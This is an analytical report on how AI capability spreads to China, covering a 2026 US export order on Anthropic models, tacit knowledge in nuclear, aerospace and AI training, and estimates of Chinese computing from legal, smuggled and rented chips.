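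In June 2026 the US government briefly applied export controls to the models themselves. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic on 12 June that it would need licences to provide its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any destination abroad or to foreign persons inside the United States. *Anthropic's Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

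The order was mainly about hacking. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that another company had claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen showed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to some security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that users regained access on 1 July.

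American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* treats the order as a sign that export controls are spreading from chips to models. A lasting order would make distillation from abroad much harder, but it could also damage the lead it was meant to protect. Qian cites figures showing that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, and those without permanent residence would have needed a licence to work on the controlled models. Foreign customers also have alternatives. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, use of the top Chinese laboratories' models tripled in June while use of American ones rose by two-thirds. Chinese models are much cheaper, so the order can have caused only part of this shift.

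### Do the leaders have methods that outsiders lack?

Many people in the field think ideas can't be contained for long, and the history of o1 supports this view. OpenAI published almost nothing about how it had trained o1, yet DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. SemiAnalysis lists some hints OpenAI had given: an earlier paper on rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, and the hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for programs that plan ahead. The release of o1 also showed that the approach worked, much as the V-2 had shown that long-range missiles were possible. The knowledge is also widely held within China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong developers there, so a control aimed at one or two of them would achieve little.

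The argument that leaders hold important secrets is harder to test, because outsiders can't examine what they don't know about. It is plausible, since the leaders run far more experiments and publish few of the results. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Qian, expects post-training to take about 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, up from 5 per cent in early 2024. The companies have not published most of what they have learned from post-training.

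But the lag does not prove that the secrets matter much. Estimates of China's computing power range from a seventh to a sixteenth of America's. If methods improve tenfold a year and reach everyone at once, the catch-up formula shows that this shortage alone would cause a lag of six to eight and a half months, close to what 80,000 Hours measured. With slower improvement, the formula gives about a year, which would mean that Chinese companies are doing better than one would expect from their computing power. thezvi also thinks K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training. One would expect the opposite if secret post-training methods were the main obstacle, although distillation may have helped Moonshot get around that obstacle.

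Both views can be right if each secret lasts for a few months and the leaders keep finding new ones. A laboratory that makes one important discovery every two months and keeps each one secret for six months would always have about three that its rivals lacked. Its lead would depend on how fast it makes discoveries, and so partly on how much computing it has for experiments. The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence expects the American lead to grow in 2027 because of November's chip restrictions. Defences against distillation became stronger at about the same time, so even if the lead grows, it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from China's loss of computing and how much from its loss of access to American models.

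## How far does unwritten skill keep a technology from spreading?

Some people think that tacit knowledge does more than any law to limit difficult technologies to a few countries. They reason that builders always need some of it and that it spreads only through people and practice, so even a country with every drawing has to spend time developing the skill itself.

Each part of this reasoning can fail. Somebody may write the skill down later, or build it into a machine that anyone can buy. A newcomer may already have the skill from a related industry, or may find a method that doesn't need it. Even where the reasoning holds, we can't tell from it whether the delay will be six months or twenty years.

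### Copying the atomic bomb

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case that tacit knowledge matters in a 1995 article on nuclear weapons, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They argued that if building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge and nobody practises for about two generations, the skill may die out. A country that later wanted the bomb would have to reinvent much of it, even with all the old documents. Their argument challenged the common view that the bomb cannot be uninvented. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge in his account of how to make disarmament hard to reverse.

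Mackenzie and Spinardi draw part of their evidence from the original American project, where the physicists expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, Mackenzie and Spinardi recount that a future Nobel laureate advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too simple. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

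MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but insisted that these did not replace judgement. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that an American laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress skills that only testing could maintain. But neither the laboratory staff who favoured a ban nor the computing specialists denied the role of tacit knowledge.

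The rest of the evidence concerns countries that tried to copy or buy what others had already worked out.

| Country | What it started with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A spy's detailed description of the American bomb | Four years, slightly longer than the original project |
| Britain | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos | Five years, and a design that differed from the original |
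| Pakistan | Reportedly, a proven Chinese design | Several years to master a key part of it |
| Iraq | Published research and a lot of imported equipment | Unfinished in 1991, after about fifteen years |

The countries that copied the technology repeatedly underestimated the work. When the head of the Soviet design team requested 70 people, someone asked why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. British planners in 1944 expected their atomic research establishment to employ fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon.

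These times probably overstate the effect of missing skill. A country also has to produce the nuclear material, which takes enormous factories, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that they cannot separate the time this took from the time spent on design. The Soviet Union was rebuilding after a war, Britain had less money than the United States, and Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. Pakistan is a better test because, according to news reports that Dennis cites, China supplied the design and enough material for two bombs. This help seems to have done little to speed up the Pakistani programme, but the account relies on leaks and anonymous officials, so it is weak evidence.

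A similar case arose within the United States in 1952, when it opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers could read everything Los Alamos had written. Their first two tests failed. Dennis treats the failures as evidence that the designers lacked tacit knowledge. That is partly right, but they had also chosen designs very different from those Los Alamos had built.

### Who carries the skill?

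After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would go to work for Libya, North Korea or Iran, and the United States paid for programmes to keep them in civilian jobs at home. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that this exodus never happened. States that built nuclear weapons almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists to train abroad, often in civilian laboratories, and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at the same American laboratory, Argonne. By 2003, while American programmes were still trying to keep Russian experts in Russia, the Russians had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at Russian reactor sites.

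Carrigan also describes how short a delay a missing piece of skill may cause. Iranian engineers had the information and materials to build centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but many of the machines destroyed themselves because technicians made a small mistake in handling the parts during assembly. Finding the mistake by trial and error probably took Iran a few weeks. A programme that has to discover hundreds of such details can lose years, but competent people who keep trying can make each discovery. Dennis similarly concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably does not stop it.

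MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly qualify their own argument. A country that builds the bomb later knows that it works, can learn relevant skills from civilian nuclear power, and might get by with a cruder weapon than earlier countries wanted. Skill also seems to matter most at the first step, building an atomic bomb. Four countries followed the United States from the atomic bomb to the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and three of them made the move faster than the United States had.

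### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began an experiment to find out how easily another country could design a nuclear weapon. Four countries had tested one by then, and President Kennedy had warned the year before that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) explains that the laboratory hired two physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had no access to secret information. One soon left for another job at Livermore, and a third physicist replaced him. By the spring of 1967 the pair had a design. A State Department notice published by the National Security Archive described it as workable and said the three had worked part-time. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) also tells the story.

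The result counts against the view that only an apprenticeship in a weapons laboratory can produce a designer. But nobody built the weapon, and manufacturing problems had delayed the Soviet and British teams. When the physicists wanted an experiment, they described it on paper and staff at Livermore told them what the outcome would have been. A real newcomer would have had to build the equipment, learn to use it and work out whether a surprising result was a discovery or a mistake. The physicists also took about three years, although the laboratory had planned for one.

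MacKenzie and Spinardi's prediction about lost skill has also been partly tested. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992 and has since relied on simulations and laboratory experiments to judge whether its weapons still work. Its laboratories have continued to certify them, so institutions can evidently preserve or replace some skill without the practice that produced it. But the United States lost manufacturing skill in at least one case. In the 1990s and 2000s it could not reproduce a warhead material it had made in the 1980s, because it had few records of the process and almost all the experts had left. Recovering the skill took about ten years and more than $90 million, according to *Why China has not Caught up yet*.

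### Battleships and stealth fighters

In that article, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli use the lost material as one example in a broader argument that weapons have become harder to copy as they have become more complex. They think an industrial country could copy almost any weapon before the First World War. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 has 5.6 million. More parts can interfere with one another in more ways, and engineers find many of these problems only by testing. What they learn is also spread across a large team. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so one who defected could pass on only a small fraction of what the team knew.

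The Gillis compare two attempts at imitation. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a new kind of battleship that was faster and much more heavily armed than any other. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships, and its navy had ignored reports about the new design, but it still produced comparable ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916 the two fleets' guns were about equally accurate, with British crews hitting with 2.45 per cent of their shells and German crews with 2.3 per cent.

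China began work on a stealth fighter, designed to be hard to detect by radar, in the late 1990s. It had far more help than Germany. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon computers, including designs of American stealth fighters, and its engineers examined an American stealth aircraft that Serbia had shot down in 1999. It also had licences and training from Russia, and it spent about $22 billion on military jet engines between 2010 and 2015. Yet the J-20 fighter entered service only in 2017, with weaker engines than its designers wanted and a shape that is easier to detect than that of the American F-22. The Gillis cite estimates that a J-20 cost 16 to 30 per cent less than an F-22, which is a small saving given how much access China had to American designs.

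The two cases differ in more than complexity. The political scientist Robert Farley objected that the Dreadnought mostly combined technology that several navies already had. He accepted in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that the argument was strong for very advanced systems, but pointed out that many important weapons, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to build. He also noted that China trailed the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else.

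The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that a second-best aircraft is worth little when each side is trying to detect the other first. They added that stealth had spread remarkably slowly even though its principles were public. A Soviet physicist had published the basic theory in 1962, and American professors had been publishing technical insights since the 1980s. This slow spread is good evidence that published theory is not enough, but weaker evidence that unwritten skill was the obstacle, because most countries never tried to build a stealth fighter and several could buy one from the United States.

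The Gillis had criticised Michael Horowitz, among other scholars. His theory of military diffusion stresses money and organisation, and he had written that copying particular technologies isn't difficult and that growing overlap with commercial products might make weapons easier to reverse engineer. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) took up the disagreement in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as the Gillis' article. The two sides disagree mainly about how far commercial skill carries over to weapons. The Gillis think that modern weapons need precision and materials with no civilian use, so a good car industry no longer helps a country much in building fighter jets. If they are right, their theory should apply less to AI, where civilian companies lead and the military borrows from them.

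China has made more progress since 2019 than the article suggested. The Aviationist (2025) put the J-20 fleet at well over 300. The Gillis described the engine China had originally intended for the aircraft as stuck on problems nobody could explain. It was in limited production by early 2026, according to the defence website 19FortyFive, though The Aviationist says it may still fall short of the best Western engines. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports a US Air Force analysis that finds Chinese experts credit American success to technology, when it depends more on how the aircraft work with the rest of the force. The US Air Force has some interest in reaching that conclusion, but this kind of organisational skill would certainly be hard to steal.

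The Gillis may also have judged the time China took too harshly. The J-20 took about twenty years, roughly as long as the F-22. But the Americans had already built two other stealth aircraft, while China had been making fighters based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Since China started further behind and took about as long, it must have gained something from imitation.

### A moon rocket's engine and a landing booster

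In 2012, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center found that some of the skill used to build the F-1, the engine that powered the first stage of the Saturn V moon rocket, had been lost. The Saturn V had last flown in 1973, and they took an F-1 apart because NASA wanted to know whether an updated version could power a new rocket. The drawings had survived, but they did not fully describe the engine. Workers in the 1960s had welded and finished each F-1 by hand, fixing small problems as they found them, and had not recorded many of these changes.

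The engineers scanned the parts to make a computer model of the engine as it had been built. They then refurbished one component, the gas generator that drives the fuel pumps, and fired it successfully in January 2013. The companies that proposed a new version redesigned the engine to have far fewer parts and used modern manufacturing instead of training new welders in the old methods, so the lost handwork no longer mattered. NASA never ordered the new engine, and nobody knows what other problems would have appeared. Still, the case suggests that people exaggerate how much a lost skill matters when they assume that a later builder must make an exact copy.

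Booster recovery is a clearer example of a feat that few could repeat even though everyone could watch it. On 21 December 2015 SpaceX launched satellites into orbit and landed the rocket's first stage upright near the launch site. No one had landed the first stage of an orbital rocket under its own power before, though ships had recovered the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters after they parachuted into the sea. Some of the key theory was public. Researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had published a method for calculating a landing path that uses little fuel, and one of them, Lars Blackmore, later led SpaceX's work on landing.

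On 13 November 2025 Blue Origin, also American, became the second company to land an orbital booster. By the end of that year SpaceX had done it more than 500 times. Two Chinese rockets, the private company LandSpace's Zhuque-3 and the state-built Long March 12A, made their first landing attempts in December 2025. Both reached orbit but lost their first stages.

Skill explains only part of why SpaceX was the only company landing orbital boosters for ten years. Blue Origin had landed a smaller, suborbital rocket a month before SpaceX's first success. It spent most of the next ten years building an orbital rocket, and landed the booster on that rocket's second flight. Many other rocket makers doubted that reuse would save money. Europe chose a throwaway design for its Ariane 6 in 2014 and kept to it. SpaceX crashed several boosters before its first success, which it could afford because customers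 had already paid for each launch. A competitor with two launches a year gets far less practice.

### What skill does AI training need?

AI developers have published unusually frank records of training runs, which show where staff rely on judgement. In 2022 Meta released the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model it trained on 992 chips. Staff restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months, sometimes because a machine had failed and sometimes because the model's error had suddenly risen instead of falling. When the error rose, they had to guess at a remedy, such as returning to a saved copy and making smaller adjustments to the parameters.

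Google saw about 20 such jumps when it trained its PaLM model the same year. Each time, its engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. This worked, though they didn't know what caused the jumps. The skipped data wasn't bad, since the same batches caused no trouble when the engineers tried them at a different point in the run.

Other developers have since put some of this skill into writing. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained its V3 model without any unrecoverable jumps. In 2025 Moonshot published the details of a change to the training method that let it train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with no jumps at all. A newcomer can now copy that method and may never need the skill that OPT's staff were struggling to acquire.

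Keeping chips working gets harder as their number grows. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half an hour. Meta's software handled nearly all of the 419 interruptions automatically, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times. But writing that software took a lot of experience, and few organisations have had 16,000 chips to practise on.

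Some mistakes in AI training make a model worse without stopping the run. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, described one in a 2025 training guide. Its staff had trained a small model, SmolLM3, on a trillion tokens when they noticed that it was doing worse than expected. They traced the fault to the way the code set the model's starting values on different chips, fixed it and began again. They recognised the problem partly because they knew how well a similar model of theirs had done at the same stage, which a team training its first model would not have known.

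Measurement has replaced some of the personal judgement involved in choosing training data. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared ways of filtering web pages and found that filters that agreed more closely with human raters did not produce better models. Hugging Face had a language model grade web pages for educational value, trained a small program to imitate the grades, and released both the program and the filtered text, so anyone can use them without being able to judge the pages equally well themselves.

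Judging experiments may be the hardest skill to acquire, because developers have to predict from small models what will work in a large one. Even leading developers have got this badly wrong. In 2020 OpenAI researchers concluded from smaller training runs that developers with more computing should spend most of it on making models larger. Other laboratories followed this advice until 2022, when DeepMind showed that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and much more training data, beat one with 280 billion parameters that had used about the same amount of computing. The correction could be written down in a few pages, so developers everywhere could apply it to their next model.

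### How quickly have new laboratories acquired it?

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and about 19 months later, in February 2025, its Grok 3 model was among the best in the world on several tests. The J-20 and India's cryogenic engine took far longer. But xAI had billions of dollars and a founding team from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading laboratories, so it bought much of the skill rather than developing it. DeepSeek is better evidence that people can develop the skill for themselves, because most of its researchers had trained in China. It also had a head start, though, since the hedge fund that created it had been running a cluster of about 10,000 AI chips since 2021.

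Money and chips don't guarantee a good AI model. Meta had plenty of both, and years of experience, when its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025. It postponed the largest of them, then invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive to lead a new laboratory and offered researchers from rival companies enormous pay packages. By then only three of the fourteen people who wrote the first Llama paper were still at Meta. Meta may have lost important skill when the others left, but poor management or a few bad technical choices could also explain the models' poor reception. The size of the pay offers at least shows that Meta's leaders thought they were missing something they couldn't get from published papers.

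These cases suggest that a capable group with enough chips needs one to two years to acquire the tacit knowledge for training a competitive model. This is probably faster than in aerospace because AI teams can practice more often and lose less when they fail. A failed launch destroys the rocket, and its builders may wait a year for another attempt. An AI team can run hundreds of small experiments in a week, and when a large run goes wrong, it can usually return to a saved copy. This advantage shrinks at the frontier, where each run costs hundreds of millions of dollars and a team can learn to operate 100,000 chips only if it has them.

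### Do AI agents supply the missing skill?

Tacit knowledge can become part of a tool. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory needed one technician who had somehow learned to make it work, but companies later built machines that did most of the job. Coding and research agents, which are AI models that write programs, run them and respond to the results, could do something similar for AI training. An agent can read an error log, recognise a fault that other teams have described and suggest the usual repair.

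In 2019, the Gillis argued that computer-aided design had never removed the need for experienced engineers, and they expected that AI, too, would only complement human intuition. AI agents now write and debug much more of the code themselves than the Gillis foresaw, which weakens that part of their argument. But teams using agents may still need skilled people. In MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, Iraq bought many of the machines it needed but was short of people who knew how to use them. Similarly, a team that can't tell a good experiment from a bad one may not notice when an agent runs the wrong one.

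AI agents should help newcomers most with problems that someone has written about, since the models learned from those texts. They are less likely to help with what the leading laboratories have kept secret. A leader can also train agents on its own records, including thousands of unpublished failed experiments, and use those agents for months before outsiders have access to them. In an early example, Google reported in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve agent had made one of the routines used to train its Gemini models 23 per cent faster and cut total training time by 1 per cent.

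AI agents probably shorten the time a newcomer needs to train a respectable model, since that depends mostly on skills others have already described. They may also widen the gap at the frontier, where the team with the best agents and the most chips can test more ideas. There is little direct evidence about which effect is larger.

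## How much computing power have the US chip controls kept from China?

Chinese laboratories have shown that they can train good models, so their access to chips matters all the more. The United States has revised its chip controls repeatedly since October 2022, as companies found ways around them. Some were legal, such as buying chips designed to fall just below the limits or renting computing power in other countries. Companies also obtained smuggled chips. By early 2026 Chinese companies probably had access to the equivalent of nearly 3 million H100 chips. Without the controls they might have had 3 to 5 million.

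### From the A100 to the H20

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for sending China advanced AI chips and computers that contain them. The same rule also covered supercomputers (Federal Register, 2023). A chip fell under the rule only if it exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both, so Nvidia made the A800 and later the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links but about the same calculating speed. It sold them legally in China for about a year.

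In October 2023, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS replaced the limit on links with a limit on performance density, which is a chip's calculating performance divided by its area. This made it harder to get around the rule by combining many small chips. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries and to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated.

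Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had very fast memory but only about 15 per cent of the calculating speed of its best chip of the time, the H200. Training depends mostly on calculating speed, while answering users' questions depends more on memory, so the H20 was much better for answering questions than for training. Tencent still reportedly trained a large model on H20s, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

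The US government halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, which the Commerce Secretary linked to a trade deal on Chinese rare earth magnets. AP's *Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenue* reported in August that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China. China's government then restricted H20 imports.

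### Reopening sales with the H200

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip American companies were still using. It calculates about as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms on 15 January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

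To qualify, a chip needs a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H200 has the same TPP and qualifies, but Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times the performance, which puts it over the TPP limit.

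The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed 50 per cent of the number shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must check who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the United States.

Because of the testing, most of these chips, which come from Taiwan, have to pass through the United States on their way to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on such chips on the same day. Critics had objected to the earlier 15 per cent share because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and an import duty seems designed to avoid that objection.

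The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Some exporters doubted that these subsidiaries still needed licences, because BIS had moved the requirement into the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration declined to enforce. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to settle the question. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed.

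### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one abroad. The 2023 rule barred exports "for" Chinese companies without specifying whether that included renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became regular top-ten importers of AI chips. In May 2025 BIS only warned that training models for Chinese companies in data centres abroad was a sign of possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

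The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. BIS also threatens import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

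The rule's section on remote access requires a licence for chips going to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. That many chips could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 70 years. BIS adds up the use of all Chinese customers at one data centre, or across several that share work. A Chinese company can therefore rent a few hundred chips at each of many unrelated sites for experiments or serving users, but can't combine them for a large training run.

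The rule also covers indirect arrangements. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) gives the example of a customer in another country that trains models for a Chinese company. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts to serve Chinese customers after it has received its chips, even if an American company runs it. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or content, so ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could go on using rented chips to choose videos but could not train a chatbot on them. The data centre's operator would have to know which its customer was doing.

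Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS will decide case by case, so the effect will depend largely on how strict it is.

Lawyers also doubt that BIS has the power to impose all these restrictions on remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer nothing. BIS had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now argues that the 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about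 past arrangements contestable.

### How much computing does China have?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that reached Chinese companies by every route it could identify.

| Source of computing | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
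| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague estimated the total from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same figure. The ranges are so wide that the agreement may be partly luck.

Chips designed to fall below the limits make up most of the legal purchases. The A800, H800, H20 and AMD's similar MI308X account for about 400,000 of the 460,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly all the rest are A100s bought before October 2022. The H800s were probably the most valuable for training, and DeepSeek used them for V3. Chinese companies also bought about 1.5 million H20s. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but that figure understates their usefulness for serving customers.

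China's share of the world's computing power depends on whether one counts smuggled and rented chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of it at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. If the world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk reports, counting smuggled chips raises the share to about 8 per cent, and counting rented ones raises it to about 13 per cent.

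### Rented computing and Megaspeed

Rented computing is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's table. ChinaTalk listed the overseas data centres known to serve Chinese companies, guessed a range for each, and added an allowance for those it had not found. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese customers, and none would answer.

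The delay in sending data over long distances, which ChinaTalk cites, seems a weak reason to doubt that Chinese companies could use this computing for large training runs. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and it makes little difference if the engineers' instructions arrive a fraction of a second late. China's limits on sending personal data abroad are probably more of a nuisance.

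If the November rule ended all renting, Chinese companies would lose over a third of the computing in ChinaTalk's count. That would set them back about five months by the catch-up formula if methods improve threefold a year, or about two and a half months if they improve tenfold. The real loss should be smaller, since BIS may license some contracts and exempts others. According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), Chinese AI companies were also trying to secure overseas capacity before the rule arrived.

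Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware in two years without needing a licence. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips freely until the November rule, and that the law on renting them to Chinese customers was at best unclear.

American authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed also sent chips into China, which would have been illegal. Its import records up to November 2025 show at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. Megaspeed denies diverting any. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and in late November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist. Renting and smuggling are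 hard to tell apart on paper, because an exporter sees the same order from the same data centre company either way.

### How to count smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold to a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from diversions and once from resales.

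From the supply end, Epoch AI added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported for 2024 and 2025 and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nine-tenths of this comes from Megaspeed's missing chips and the Super Micro case, in which US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker, including a co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of equipment to China. Epoch AI reduced the figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. The Super Micro indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of servers as having reached China.

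Epoch AI then raised the figure to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that about a quarter of all smuggled chips had been discovered, but it allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If half of the alleged chips reached China and those were a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total would be about 560,000, close to the median of 530,000 that Epoch AI obtained with this method.

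Epoch AI estimated how many chips reached buyers in China in 2024 by multiplying the number of sellers there by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Many handled a few dozen chips a month, while one described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and added roughly a fifth for chips that users import directly. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

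Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with random values for each uncertain quantity and averaged the results. Averaging narrows the range, which makes sense only if the two methods go wrong for different reasons. Both methods use some of the same cases and news reports, so the published range is probably too narrow.

Other estimates are somewhat lower but not independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, and ChinaTalk and Epoch AI built on its method. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers' figures were true.

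Customs records give a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Super Micro case. Some of the servers may have contained no AI chips, and trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. But smuggling on that scale through one country would be consistent with a total of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents.

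The median estimate of smuggled computing power is about a third of the computing power inside China, or less than a quarter of the total if computing rented abroad is included. Smuggled chips are also worth less to their owners than the same chips bought legally. Buyers may pay one and a half to two times the normal price, and Nvidia does not service the chips when they break. Many sales are small, which helps a university laboratory more than a company that wants 50,000 chips in one building.

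### Approvals and deliveries

The US government approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November 2026, reported in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Tencent received approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD together account for 31 per cent of the total, and all four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

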